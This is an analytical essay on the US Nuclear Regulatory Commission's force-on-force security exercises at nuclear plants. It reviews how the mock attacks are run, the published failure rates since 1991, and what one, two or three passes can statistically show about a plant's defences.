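# What passing a force-on-force exercise shows about a nuclear plant's real defences

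## How a force-on-force exercise is run and what a pass is said to prove

A force-on-force exercise is a live mock attack on a nuclear power plant. A trained team carrying simulated weapons tries to reach and "destroy" the equipment that keeps the reactor's fuel cool, while the plant's own guards try to stop it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, has held such exercises regularly since 1991.

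Plants used to fail force-on-force exercises often. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026), a critique for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Edwin Lyman counts 27 failures among the 57 plants that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had tested by 1998. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 shows zero to two failed exercises a year since 2018. The drop could reflect better defences, guards who have learned the test, or mock attackers who simulate only a limited threat.

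### What the guards must protect, and against whom

Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so saboteurs could cause a release of radiation by disabling the systems that cool the reactor core or the pool that holds spent fuel. The licensee, the company licensed to run the plant, is responsible for preventing this and relies on a private guard force.

No private company could defend a site against every conceivable attack, so the NRC defines the attacker that a licensee must be able to defeat, called the design basis threat. The NRC's report for 2025 defines it as a set of "adversary characteristics, equipment, attack mechanisms, and tactics". Its general outline is public, but the details, such as the attackers' weapons, are classified. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, a January 2014 briefing for Congress,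 traces this limit on licensees' responsibility to a 1967 rule under which nuclear plants need not defend themselves against an "enemy of the United States". When the NRC toughened the design basis threat in 2003, after the September 11 attacks, it described the new version as the "largest reasonable threat" that a regulated private guard force should have to face. The design basis threat therefore limits what a licensee must defend against, and is only partly an estimate of what terrorists might do.

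Inside the plant, the defenders protect target sets. A target set is a minimum combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the core or the spent fuel. Reactors have back-up systems, so if attackers disable one component, another can usually do the same job. To succeed, they must disable every member of a set.

The protective strategy is the licensee's plan for detecting, delaying and stopping attackers before they can do that. It works as a chain:

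- sensors at the perimeter pick up an intrusion;
- the alarm reaches staff in the plant's alarm stations, who use cameras and lighting to judge what it means;
- those staff alert the armed responders;
- the responders reach protected firing positions in time to intercept the attackers.

A plan can look sound on paper and still fail at any of these links, which is the main argument for staging a mock attack. *Additional Background on NRC's Force-on-Force Program*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff paper of February 2026, reports that weaknesses have become fewer over time, but that exercises still reveal some that an inspector could not readily find in security plans.

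The team that plays the attackers is the mock adversary force. Its members train to NRC standards, although the nuclear industry manages the teams.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tested each site about once every eight years before September 2001, according to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* (2024). It moved to a three-year cycle in 2004, and Congress made that cycle a legal requirement in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

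### An inspection as run in 2025

An inspection is the NRC's whole visit to a site, and an exercise is one mock attack within it. In 2025, the NRC planned two exercises for each inspection of a power plant, and inspectors spent two separate weeks there. The plan had included three exercises until 2014, and the NRC cut the number to one in 2026.

During the planning week, the inspectors tour the site, read the written protective strategy, and note how many defenders there are and where they take up position. They then hold tabletop drills, playing through a series of attacks on a mock-up of the plant to test the strategy against each. The drills also cover what local police, federal agencies and emergency planners would do. The inspectors use the drills, the tour and earlier inspection reports to write the attack scenarios for the exercises, which are meant to target the places where the defence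 looks weakest. Serving members of US Special Operations Command, which oversees the American military's special forces, advise them on the scenarios.

At the end of the week, the inspectors give the scenarios to the mock adversary force, which writes a detailed mission plan for each one. The inspection team approves the plans and passes them to the licensee, whose staff need them to prepare the exercise schedule and the instructions for its controllers. Some of the licensee's employees therefore know the plan of attack beforehand, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the guards taking part know only that the attack will come within a period of several hours.

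The inspectors return after two weeks, which will become three weeks from 2027. In the meantime, the mock attackers rehearse and the licensee works out how to simulate actions that can't be done safely for real. According to the NRC staff paper, the licensee may also object to parts of a scenario if it considers the scenario unrealistic, beyond the design basis threat, or short on detail.

During the exercise week, the licensee fields two guard forces so that the plant is never left undefended. One protects the site as usual, and the other fights the mock attackers. Both sides in the exercise carry weapons that fire blanks and laser pulses, and wear sensors that register hits. The NRC supplies this equipment through the Department of Energy, which has its own standard for testing and calibrating it. The participants have to simulate explosives and the breaching of barriers by other means.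 Controllers monitor the exercise and keep it within its rules, and a serious failure of control can leave the inspectors unable to tell who won.

The mock attackers then try to reach the target set and "destroy" it, and the guards try to cut them off.

Inspectors watch the exercise and sit in on the licensee's critique afterwards. They check that the licensee has logged any problems for correction, then rate the exercise. Here, a pass means an exercise that the NRC rates effective, and a failure means one that it rates ineffective. Two other ratings cover partial or unusable results. NRC staff rate an exercise effective if the licensee's strategy protected the selected target set from simulated destruction. After a failure, the licensee must take stopgap measures, such as extra patrols, until it has a permanent remedy.

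### Finding faults and certifying a defence

In its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* of December 2004, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said that the exercises "are not pass/fail inspections" and called them a way to evaluate and improve security. It still gives their purpose as finding significant deficiencies in the protective strategy.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2007 describes a plant where the mock attackers exploited a lapse in how the site looked after some of its equipment. The guards still defended the plant effectively, and the licensee had broken no rule, but its managers saw the problem and changed their procedures. An exercise like this is worth holding whatever the rating, even if it predicts nothing.

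But the agency also uses the results as evidence that the plants are secure. Its staff wrote in 2026 that the programme had "verified the effectiveness of integrated defenses", meaning the combination of guards, barriers, sensors and access controls. A drill is useful for diagnosis if it finds even one real fault, but a drill that finds none is evidence that the plant is secure only if it would probably have exposed a serious fault had there been one.

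### Three claims that a pass might support

People who cite a pass may have quite different things in mind:

- **Claim A:** these guards stopped this attack on this day.
- **Claim B:** the plant would stop most attacks within the design basis threat.
- **Claim C:** the plant would stop a real attack.

Claim A is close to a plain observation, because inspectors were there and saw the outcome. It still depends on how accurately the lasers and controllers simulated who would have died and which doors would have held.

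Claim B is a generalisation. A plant has several shifts of guards, many possible approaches and more than one target set, and it must be ready at any hour of the year. Two exercises test only a few of those combinations. However, the inspectors do not pick scenarios at random. If they find the hardest attack that the design basis threat allows, a plant that survives it would probably survive easier ones too. How far a pass supports claim B therefore depends on how good the inspectors are at finding weak points, and on whether the guards perform in exercise week as they would in any other.

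Establishing claim C also requires knowing something about the attackers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant would stop 95 per cent of attacks within the design basis threat and 30 per cent of attacks beyond it, and that one in five real attacks would be beyond it. The plant's chance of stopping a real attack is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 82 per cent. Exercises that stay within the design basis threat can help to estimate the 95 per cent figure. They provide no evidence of how often real attackers would exceed that threat, and little evidence of how well the guards would perform if they did.

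The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes claim B, although it doesn't refer to "most" attacks. Its *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the part of the inspection manual that gives the reason for each inspection, requires inspectors to check that a licensee "has the capability to protect its target sets" from a design basis attacker. This describes a standing ability, which goes well beyond the result of a single exercise.

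The agency is more careful about claim C. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, last updated in 2020, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) answers the question of whether any exercise can fully prepare a plant for an actual terrorist attack. It says that good security, training and periodic exercises should prepare a licensee for an attack "equivalent to the DBT", the design basis threat, but doesn't mention a stronger attack. In the report for 2025, the NRC calls the exercises the most realistic evaluation available "short of an actual attack". This only compares them with the alternatives, so it could be true even if the exercises were fairly unrealistic.

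The NRC's publicity is sometimes less precise. Its 2024 backgrounder ends by calling nuclear plants "among the best protected private sector facilities in the nation". That may well be true, but the exercises cannot show it. The NRC says it knows of no other federal regulator that runs such exercises at private sites, so there are no other results to compare.

### From "high" to "reasonable" assurance

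The NRC has also changed its wording on assurance. Its report for 2007 discussed determining whether licensees could provide "high assurance of adequate protection" against the design basis threat. In the report for 2025, the requirement is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection".

The agency denies that this lowers the standard. The manual quotes an instruction from the Commission, the appointed members who head the NRC, telling staff that "high assurance" in the security regulations is equivalent to "reasonable assurance" when they decide what level of regulation is appropriate. The index of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2016 Commission Papers* dates the instruction to 5 October 2016. The 2020 page of questions and answers still has "high assurance". In June 2026, the agency proposed a broad revision of its security rules in its *Modernizing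 Security Requirements* (2026) and undertook to keep "reasonable assurance" as the standard.

The new wording is therefore only weak evidence that the standard is weaker. A bigger problem is that neither phrase gives a probability. If the NRC had said that a plant should stop nine in ten attacks within the design basis threat, anyone could work out how many failures would be too many. With "high" or "reasonable" assurance, some readers could find one failed exercise in twenty reassuring and others could find it alarming.

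### Three explanations for the fall in failures

Licensees may have become better at defending their plants. The NRC credits them with substantial improvements, including well-trained guards, robust barriers, and better detection and surveillance. Even Lyman, who accuses the agency of dismantling its own security oversight, writes that performance has "improved significantly" since the 1990s. If so, guards pass more often because they would stop more attacks of any kind, and all three claims are more likely to be true.

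**Test-specific learning** raises the score on the exercise without raising the chance of stopping a real attack. Licensees hold their own exercises in the years between inspections, and they have been through many rounds of the NRC's. Without cheating, they could have learned a good deal about how inspectors build a scenario, how controllers treat a simulated explosion, or how to get the best out of laser equipment. This would make claim A true more often, but not claims B and C.

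The mock adversary force may be easier to beat than the real attackers it represents. A fixed limit on the mock force would not by itself make failures rarer over time, so this explanation also requires something to have changed. Licensees may have built their defences up to the known limit while real attackers acquired means beyond it, in which case claim B could be true and claim C doubtful. Or the mock force may now operate further below the limit than it once did, which would put even claim B in question.

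More than one of these explanations can apply to the same change at a plant. If a licensee adds a barrier on the route the mock attackers took last time, that route becomes harder for any attacker. The licensee has also prepared for an attack it has already seen, and the barrier will help it in the next exercise even if no real attacker would ever have come that way.

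## The published failure rates from 1991 to 2025

Nearly half of the plants that the NRC tested in the 1990s failed. The agency began a redesigned programme in November 2004, and the mock attackers won only twice in its first three years. Failures have stayed rare since. Almost all of the drop in the failure rate came between 1998 and 2004, while the NRC was replacing one test with another, rather than gradually as guards gained experience.

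In the table below, the figures for the 1990s are Lyman's. His former colleague Dave Lochbaum summarised the NRC's results for 2012 in *Nuclear Plant Security Report for 2012* (2013) and for 2013 in *Nuclear inSecurity* (2014). The remaining figures come from annual editions of the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program*.

The definition of failure varies by source. The 1990s figures are for plants whose guards could not stop the mock attackers from reaching their goal. The figures from 2004 to 2013 are for exercises in which the attackers "destroyed" a complete target set, and those from 2015 on are for exercises that the NRC rated ineffective. A dash marks a missing figure.

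| Period | Sites or inspections | Exercises | Failures | Other outcomes | Failures per exercise | Failures per site or inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1998 | 57 plants | – | 27 plants | – | – | 47% |
| Nov 2004–Dec 2007 | 64 sites | 172 | 2 | 5 indeterminate, 6 cancelled | 1% | 3% |
| 2008–2011 | not consulted | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2012 | 23 plants | at least 46 | 1 | – | 2% or less | 4% |
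| 2013 | 23 sites | about 65 | 1 | 2 indeterminate, 2 cancelled | 2% | 4% |
| 2014 | not consulted | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2015–2017 | about 20 a year | – | about 1 or 2 a year | – | – | about 5–10% |
| 2018–2021 | – | – | 1, 1, 0 and 1 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 18 inspections | 36 | 2 | 3 indeterminate, 1 cancelled | 6% | 6–11% |
| 2023 | 18 inspections | 35 | 1 | 1 indeterminate | 3% | 6% |
| 2024 | 19 inspections | 38 | 0 | 4 indeterminate | 0% | 0% |
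| 2025 | 18 inspections | 33 | 2 | 1 marginal, 3 cancelled | 6% | 6–11% |

The law requires the NRC to report every year, so results also exist for 2008–2011 and 2014, and a bad year among them would change the overall findings. The totals for 2013, 2022, 2024 and 2025 each include one fuel factory, which the NRC tests in much the same way as a power plant. The exercise totals exclude cancelled exercises, and the 2013 total also excludes the two exercises with indeterminate results.

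### The result of the 1990s

In the 1990s the NRC ran its force-on-force exercises under the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation (OSRE). By 1998, according to Lyman, the programme had covered all but 11 of the 68 plants then operating. The owners had strengthened their security before the tests, so the same plants might have done worse at other times.

The NRC's history of its exercises, appended to the report for 2006, describes the earlier programme but gives no tally to compare with Lyman's.

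The results embarrassed the industry, which, in Lyman's account, pressed the NRC to end the programme. The NRC did so in the summer of 1998. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the test team, filed a formal dissent that several colleagues endorsed. The dissenters took their concerns to the press, and the NRC reinstated the programme. Exercises continued until September 2001, but Lyman's figures stop at 1998.

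### Exercises or plants

In 2025, NRC inspectors rated two of 33 exercises ineffective, a failure rate of 6 per cent. The exercises were part of 18 inspections, and the public version of the report doesn't show whether both failures happened at the same site. The share of sites that failed was 6 per cent if they did and 11 per cent if they didn't.

The rate per exercise estimates how often a mock attack of this kind beats the guards. The rate per site is the share of plants where at least one attack succeeded. This is closer to what someone living near a plant would want to know, but it also depends on how many exercises the NRC runs at each site. If the attackers had a 5 per cent chance of winning any one exercise, independently of the others, the chance that a site would lose at least once would be 5 per cent with one exercise, about 10 per cent with two and about 14 per cent with three.

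Much of the apparent disagreement over the figures comes from the choice between counting exercises and counting plants. Lochbaum put the success rate for 2012 at about 98 per cent, because the guards lost one of at least 46 exercises. Those exercises took place at 23 plants, so the same loss means that one plant in 23, or 4 per cent, failed.

Lyman writes that "about five to ten percent of plants still fail the test each year". He must mean plants tested that year, since the NRC visits only about a third of them annually. The NRC's report for 2022 gives the same range, with about one or two ineffective exercises a year, or one or two per 20 inspections. One or two failures among all 58 sites with operating reactors in 2022 would be only 2 or 3 per cent.

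Lyman's range is a little too high for some years, since there were no failures in 2020 or 2024. Pooling the results from 2022 to 2025 gives steadier rates. There were five failures in 142 exercises (3.5 per cent), and at most five of the 73 inspections included a failure (7 per cent). The counts are still small enough that one failure more or less would change these rates noticeably.

Repeat visits also complicate the count. The NRC made 66 inspections of 64 sites between November 2004 and the end of 2007. In 2023, it included the results of a re-inspection among that year's 33 effective exercises. When a plant does badly, corrects the fault and passes a second test, as the programme requires, the second test adds a pass and slightly lowers the failure rate, even though no other plant has improved.

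The way exercises without a clear result are counted could affect the failure rate more than the choice between calculating it per exercise and per site. From 2022 to 2025, inspectors declared five exercises ineffective and eight indeterminate, meaning that they could not tell who would have won. If the attackers would have won all eight, the failure rate per exercise would rise from 3.5 to 9 per cent. That assumption is extreme, but the 3.5 per cent figure also rests on an assumption, because it treats all eight as successes.

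Even allowing for all this, the failure rate fell after the 1990s. The OSRE figure is a rate per plant, so the fair comparison is with the 3 per cent of sites that failed in the first round of the new programme. At the old rate, about 30 of the 64 sites would have failed instead of two.

Comparing individual exercises is rougher, because Lyman does not give the number held at each plant in the 1990s. If each plant held three, as the NRC planned for each inspection after 2004, and every failing plant lost only one, the attackers would have won 27 exercises out of 171, or 16 per cent. In the first round of the new programme, they won two out of 172.

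### The break between 1998 and 2004

The NRC suspended the exercises after the attacks of September 2001. It didn't want to distract guards who were already on the highest level of alert and busy with new security measures. By the time full testing resumed in November 2004, a good deal had changed. The agency's history in the report for 2006 covers the following:

- **Threat:** the NRC issued a tougher design basis threat in April 2003.
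- **Defences:** from February 2002, it ordered plants to add guards, patrols and security posts, among other measures.
- **Attackers:** a standing mock adversary force replaced teams put together from various sources.
- **Frequency:** the three-year cycle replaced the eight-year one.
- **Equipment:** laser gear largely replaced dummy weapons, with which controllers had decided who was hit.
- **Scoring:** the NRC tried out a new procedure for rating the seriousness of findings, and said that it would look at weaknesses in the guards' performance as well as at whether they had protected the target set.

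Because all of these changed within about three years, we cannot tell from the totals how much each contributed. An experiment to separate their effects would have run the old test on the improved plants, or the new test on plants that had not yet improved. The NRC published no such comparison with these figures.

The timing does suggest that better defences explain part of the fall in the failure rate. The NRC gave plants until 29 October 2004 to implement their revised security plans, and the first round of full inspections began days later, so every plant in that round had just finished a large, compulsory upgrade. The tougher design basis threat should also have made the exercises harder to pass, which makes the fall more impressive if the mock attackers were as capable as that threat specified.

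The NRC and Lyman disagree about who played the attackers in the earlier exercises, so it is unclear whether the opposition later became stronger or weaker. The NRC says that plant operators assembled the old teams, often from their own guards, other plants' guards and state police. If so, the guards won more often even though they faced stronger attackers. Lyman says that the NRC provided the attackers in the 1990s, with help from contractors who had served in the special forces. In that case, the industry took over a job that the regulator used to do, and weaker attackers could explain some of the fall in failure rates.

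The plants had also had a chance to practise. Between 2002 and 2004, the NRC introduced the new programme in stages that involved 56 per cent of the country's commercial plants. It began with tabletop drills at seven sites, then held pilot exercises at 15 from February 2003 and transitional exercises at 13 new or repeat sites in 2004. The NRC's history describes what these trials tested but not how many plants failed, so any gradual fall in failures during those years would not appear in the published totals.

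### A low and roughly level count

According to the NRC, guards in the new programme had faced 128 exercises at 43 sites by the end of 2006 without losing a complete target set. Both losses in the first round came in 2007, when there were 44 exercises. The failure rate for that year was about 5 per cent per exercise, similar to the rates in 2022 and 2025.

From 2004 on, failures were rarest at the beginning. This is evidence against one of the three explanations for the fall, that guards mainly learned the test by taking it repeatedly. If they had, failures should have started high and fallen with each three-year round. Test-specific learning could still have contributed if it happened earlier, through the trials or the exercises that plants hold for themselves. It could also have continued later without lowering the count if inspectors made their scenarios harder at about the same pace.

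Security may have changed since 2004 even though the number of failed exercises has stayed level. Plants may have improved while the tests became harder, or let standards slip while the tests became easier.

The NRC rated eight exercises ineffective from 2018 to 2025, an average of one a year. The zero for 2020 deserves little weight because the NRC suspended the exercises when the pandemic began, and from August it held limited drills that it did not rate as effective or ineffective. Plants could use their own mock attackers and laser equipment for these drills. Two plants still had limited drills in 2022, so they do not appear in that year's totals.

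None of the 38 full exercises in 2024 ended in failure, though four were indeterminate. That year had the fewest failures of the four from 2022 to 2025, but it also had the most findings, which are lapses serious enough for inspectors to document. The NRC recorded ten findings from its force-on-force inspections of power plants in 2024, compared with six in 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2025.

The number of failures a year also depends on how many exercises the NRC holds. The drop from two exercises per inspection to one in 2026 should roughly halve that number. At the failure rate of the previous four years, the average would fall from about 1.25 failures a year to about 0.6, even if security at every plant stayed the same. Comparisons between the next few reports and the old ones will therefore need to use failures per exercise rather than the yearly count.

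A larger break will come after the 2026–2028 round, when the NRC plans to stop conducting exercises itself and instead observe a single exercise run by each licensee. Those results will not continue the present series, just as the results from 2004 did not continue the series from the 1990s.

### How the NRC and its critics read the figures

The NRC treats the low count as a sign of steady performance. In its report for 2007, it described the two most serious findings of the first round but said they did not amount to an industry trend. In its report for 2025, it called the number of ineffective exercises "stable" and noted that every one since 2018 had led only to a Green finding, the lowest grade of significance.

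The agency's chart of failures begins in 2018, and "stable" fairly describes the eight years it covers, but not the whole period since 1991. A reader who sees only that chart would not know that failing was once almost as common as passing.

The NRC also reported a decline in findings of all kinds from force-on-force inspections in the years before 2022. It attributed this partly to licensees' more mature security programmes and partly to a change in its own inspections, which had become more "risk-informed", meaning that inspectors concentrated on the problems that matter most to overall risk. It did not offer the same explanation for the number of ineffective exercises, which had stayed at about one or two a year.

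Lochbaum used almost the same figures to ask whether the remaining failures are tolerable. He wrote that the 2012 score of 98 per cent would be excellent in a school exam but may not be high enough when the other 2 per cent involves a nuclear disaster. He also doubted that the plants would do as well in a real attack, because they had about six weeks' notice of the exercises and faced a limited number of mock attackers. Every exercise counted shared those conditions, so the results can't show how the plants would perform without them.

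Lochbaum was more even-handed about 2013, when the guards won 64 of the 65 exercises with a clear result. He accepted this as evidence of robust security, but gave equal weight to the one defeat, which he thought showed that plants could still be vulnerable more than a decade after September 2001.

Better counting would not easily settle the disagreement, because "reasonable assurance" has no number attached and so there is no agreed threshold for judging a failure rate of 3.5 per cent of exercises or 7 per cent of inspections. A failed exercise also does far less harm than a successful attack. The licensee can correct the weakness before anyone exploits it, and Lochbaum counted the 2012 defeat in the programme's favour for that reason. He argued that if the guards won every time, people might suspect that the exercises had become too easy.

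Lyman thinks the regulator should keep running a demanding test because failures still occur, so he opposes the plan to let licensees run the exercises. The industry proposed much the same arrangement after the OSRE results, and Orrik objected then that it would leave the NRC approving whatever the industry decided it could afford.

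## How much one, two or three exercises can show

A plant inspected by the NRC in 2025 could pass at most two exercises, and its next inspection would be about three years later. A plant inspected in 2026 can pass only one. The published counts cover the whole industry, but people who rely on a pass usually want to know about one plant. So few exercises provide limited statistical evidence about that plant, although inspectors can learn more from them by choosing the attacks well.

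### What a run of passes rules out

If a plant would lose a fixed share, p, of mock attacks, and the result of one exercise does not affect the next, its chance of passing n exercises in a row is (1 − p)^n. A plant that would lose half of mock attacks would pass one exercise half the time, two in a row a quarter of the time, and three in a row an eighth of the time.

Statisticians can also use a clean record to work out how high a plant's probability of failing an exercise could plausibly be. They usually take the failure probability that would still give the plant a 5 per cent chance of passing all n exercises. This is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and they call it the 95 per cent upper bound.

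| Passes in a row, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the chance of losing an exercise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 29 | 9.8% |

These bounds are not estimates of a plant's actual loss rate. A plant with two passes is probably far better than one that loses 78 per cent of attacks, but the evidence for that comes from other sources, such as inspections of its barriers and alarms or the record of similar plants.

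Claim B, that a plant would stop most attacks within the design basis threat, is modest if "most" means more than half, but supporting it at this level of confidence still takes five straight passes. Getting the upper bound on the plant's failure rate below 10 per cent takes 29. A plant would need more than 40 years to complete that many at two exercises every three years, and more than 80 at one every three years.

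A plant's early passes may be evidence about a defence that no longer exists, because over two decades guards retire, licensees rewrite their plans, and the NRC changes the test. A plant that has won every exercise since November 2004 has about 15 passes. Counting them all would lower the bound to 18 per cent, but that assumes the defence and the test have stayed the same.

### How precise the industry's figures are

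The industry as a whole has held enough exercises to support firmer conclusions. The table below gives exact binomial 95 per cent confidence intervals for four of the published results. Each interval covers the underlying failure rates reasonably compatible with the count.

| Result | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 27 of 57 plants, 1991–1998 | 47% | 34–61% |
| 2 of 64 sites, 2004–2007 | 3% | 0.4–11% |
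| 2 of 172 exercises, 2004–2007 | 1.2% | 0.1–4.1% |
| 2 of 33 exercises, 2025 | 6.1% | 0.7–20% |

The second row counts both failures from 2004–2007 because the NRC recorded them at two separate sites. Its interval is far below the 1990s interval, so luck cannot explain the fall in the share of plants that failed.

However, chance could explain the apparent rise in the failure rate from 1.2 per cent of exercises to 6.1 per cent. The intervals for the two periods overlap. If the true rate had been the same in both, at least two of the four failures would have fallen in 2025 about one time in eight.

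The eight yearly counts from 2018 to 2025 vary between zero and two, which raises a similar question. Testing whether they fit a constant failure rate requires the number of exercises each year, and the pandemic cut that number sharply. The NRC completed one full inspection in 2020 and listed a single rated exercise. According to the NRC's report for 2021, inspectors ran one exercise at each of 12 power plants and two at a fuel factory that year, and held limited drills at six other plants. The report's table of outcomes lists 17 effective exercises, but only 14 full exercises took place, so the table seems to include the six unrated drills.

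Daily Energy Insider's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission release security inspection report* gives 21 force-on-force inspections for 2018, which would normally mean about 42 exercises. The figure of 40 for 2019 is an assumption based on a typical year.

| Year | Exercises | Failures | Failures expected at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 42 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 2019 | about 40 | 1 | 1.3 |
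| 2020 | 1 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 2021 | 14 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2022 | 36 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 35 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 38 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 2025 | 33 | 2 | 1.1 |

The yearly failure counts fit a constant rate very well. If every exercise had the same 3.3 per cent risk of failure, chance alone would make the counts at least this uneven about four times in five.

There were three failures in roughly 97 exercises in the first four years and five in 142 in the next four. This supports the NRC's description of the counts as stable, but eight failures are too few to show that security was stable. The figures are compatible with a failure rate that fell by three-quarters between the two periods or one that rose sevenfold.

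### Why an industry average cannot certify a plant

In one imaginary industry, every plant would lose 3.5 per cent of its exercises. In another, 19 plants out of 20 would lose only 1 per cent, and the twentieth would lose half. The average failure rate per exercise is about 3.5 per cent in both, so their annual reports would look much the same, even though people living near the twentieth plant would be much less well protected than everyone else.

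One round of exercises would not reliably identify that plant, since it would pass a single exercise half the time and two in a row a quarter of the time. But over several rounds, the same few sites would account for most of the failures. The NRC knows which plants failed and could look for this pattern, but outsiders have only the published totals.

### How far a pass should change someone's mind

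Bayes' theorem is a rule for combining new evidence with an earlier estimate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of plants are weak, and that a weak plant passes an exercise 60 per cent of the time and a sound one 98 per cent.

Out of 1,000 such plants, 200 are weak and 800 are sound. In the first exercise, 120 weak plants and 784 sound ones pass. The chance that a plant with one pass is weak is therefore 120 out of 904, or 13 per cent. After a second exercise, 72 weak plants and 768 sound ones have passed both, and the chance falls to 9 per cent. A third pass would lower it to 5 per cent.

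A failure would change the estimate much more. In the first exercise, 80 weak plants and 16 sound ones fail, so a plant that fails has an 83 per cent chance of being weak.

The result depends heavily on how often weak plants pass. The next table keeps the other assumptions and changes only that one.

| Share of exercises that a weak plant passes | Chance it is weak after one pass | After two | After three |
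|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 13% | 9% | 5% |
| 90% | 19% | 17% | 16% |

If weak plants pass nine times in ten, three passes barely improve on the starting estimate of 20 per cent.

In the main example, 9.6 per cent of exercises would end in failure, but the published figure for 2022 to 2025 was 3.5 per cent. The example's assumptions must therefore be too pessimistic in some respect, and there are two simple ways to correct them. One is to assume that only about 4 per cent of plants are weak, in which case a plant with two passes has a 1.5 per cent chance of being weak. The other is to assume that 20 per cent are weak but that weak plants pass nine exercises in ten, which leaves a 17 per cent chance after two passes.

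Both versions predict a failure rate close to the real one, so counting failures cannshow which is nearer the truth. To decide between them, someone would have to measure how often the exercises catch a serious weakness that is known to exist. Results from the 1990s cannot answer this, because both the test and the plants have changed since then.

### When inspectors choose the attack

The calculations so far treat an exercise as a random draw from all the attacks a plant might face. Inspectors instead aim at weak points, so a pass is stronger evidence than those calculations imply.

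If a plant had four possible approaches and its guards could defend only three of them, an attack along a randomly chosen approach would expose the flaw 25 per cent of the time. Attacks along two different approaches would expose it 50 per cent of the time, and attacks along three would expose it 75 per cent of the time. But an inspector who had already noticed the flaw during the site tour or the tabletop drills would need only one exercise to demonstrate it.

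If inspectors always pick the hardest attack the rules allow, a failure rate of 3.5 per cent per exercise overstates how often the guards would lose to an average attack within the design basis threat.

All of this depends on the inspectors' skill and on the time they have. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a paper NRC staff sent to the commissioners in February, proposed letting licensees take a larger part in designing the exercises. The NRC would still choose the target sets, the directions of attack and the features of the design basis threat to include. The licensee would turn these into a detailed scenario, which the NRC would review and approve. The staff expected most licensees to accept the offer, and the commissioners approved the change in April.

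The staff estimated that inspectors would spend 32 hours reviewing a licensee's scenarios, compared with 96 hours developing their own. They acknowledged that scenario quality could vary from plant to plant and that the public might see the oversight as less direct. Licensees know their sites better than inspectors do, so some may suggest attacks an inspector would have missed. But a licensee has little incentive to write the scenario most likely to defeat its own guards, and inspectors with a third of the time may not notice that a harder one was possible.

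### What exercises at the same site have in common

The formula for a run of passes also holds only if the exercises are independent. Two exercises in the same week share the same terrain, barriers and protective strategy, and probably many of the same guards and controllers. If the guards are unusually alert that week, they are more likely to pass both exercises. In the Bayesian example, a second pass reduced the chance of weakness from 13 to 9 per cent, but the chance would have stayed at 13 per cent if the second exercise had merely repeated the first.

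Inspectors can reduce this overlap by making the second attack as different as possible from the first. An attack on another target set from another direction involves guards and barriers that the first may not have tested. Two contrasting exercises are therefore more useful than two similar ones, although both still share any conditions that last all week.

The exercises also test only some of a plant's guards. A plant with a badly led night shift could pass if a different shift took part. In 2021 the exercises tested even fewer guards, because the NRC asked licensees to field only those responders who might meet the attackers in the chosen scenario.

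Chance also decides some engagements. A guard may look the wrong way for a moment, or an attacker may miss an easy shot. The low failure rate suggests that sound plants seldom lose through bad luck, because if most plants are sound, they cannot be losing much more than 3.5 per cent of exercises on average. But the failure rate does not put a similar limit on how often weak plants win through good luck.

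### The cut from three exercises to one

The NRC planned three exercises per inspection, but its managers could accept fewer if, for example, bad weather forced a cancellation. According to the NRC's report for 2007, they could do so only if the guards had won at least two exercises and inspectors had found no significant problems. Otherwise, the team might have to extend its visit or return.

Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff explained in 2026 that inspectors began observing one of the licensee's own exercises to make up for the third exercise, which was dropped in 2014. Lochbaum objected to the cut at the time, arguing that fewer exercises would make the tests less valuable.

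In October 2018, the commissioners asked for a plan with only one NRC exercise and a closer inspection of one run by the licensee. The staff submitted the plan the following May, and the commissioners took five years to approve it. The NRC said in its report for 2024 that the change would reduce inspection hours, remove overlaps with other inspections, and put more emphasis on planning and evaluating the attack. The change took effect on 1 January 2026.

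A month later, the staff asked the commissioners to restore the second exercise. Under their proposal, the NRC would hold both exercises in one visit and stop observing the licensee's own. Inspectors would see two exercises at each plant every three years under either plan, so the dispute was largely about whether a licensee-run exercise could adequately replace one run by the NRC.

The NRC staff gave several reasons for preferring two of their own:

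- a single exercise may end quickly and give most of the guards little to do;
- it may test only a narrow line of attack;
- flaws in the simulation can have too much influence on the result;
- if something goes wrong, inspectors may have to come back;
- the laser equipment, mock attackers and military advisers are already on site.

Recent results support the concern about return visits. From 2022 to 2025, eight exercises were indeterminate and four more did not take place, so about one in 12 gave no usable result. If the NRC ran one exercise at each of about 18 plants a year, it could expect one or two inspections a year to end without a usable result. In 2021, when the pandemic limited 12 power plants to a single exercise each, one got an indeterminate result.

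A quick ending limits what the inspectors learn, even when the guards win. If the guards stop the attackers at the outer barriers, the inspectors see that the outer defences worked, but they learn nothing about the guards posted further in. A second attack gives the inspectors another chance to see those guards in action.

### Whether the second exercise is worth its cost

The staff estimated that dropping one exercise would save about 32 inspector hours per plant, or one day's work for a team of four. Their proposed inspection would take 144 to 208 hours with both exercises included, down from a nominal 393 under the existing procedure. Most of the saving would therefore come from other changes, such as shorter planning.

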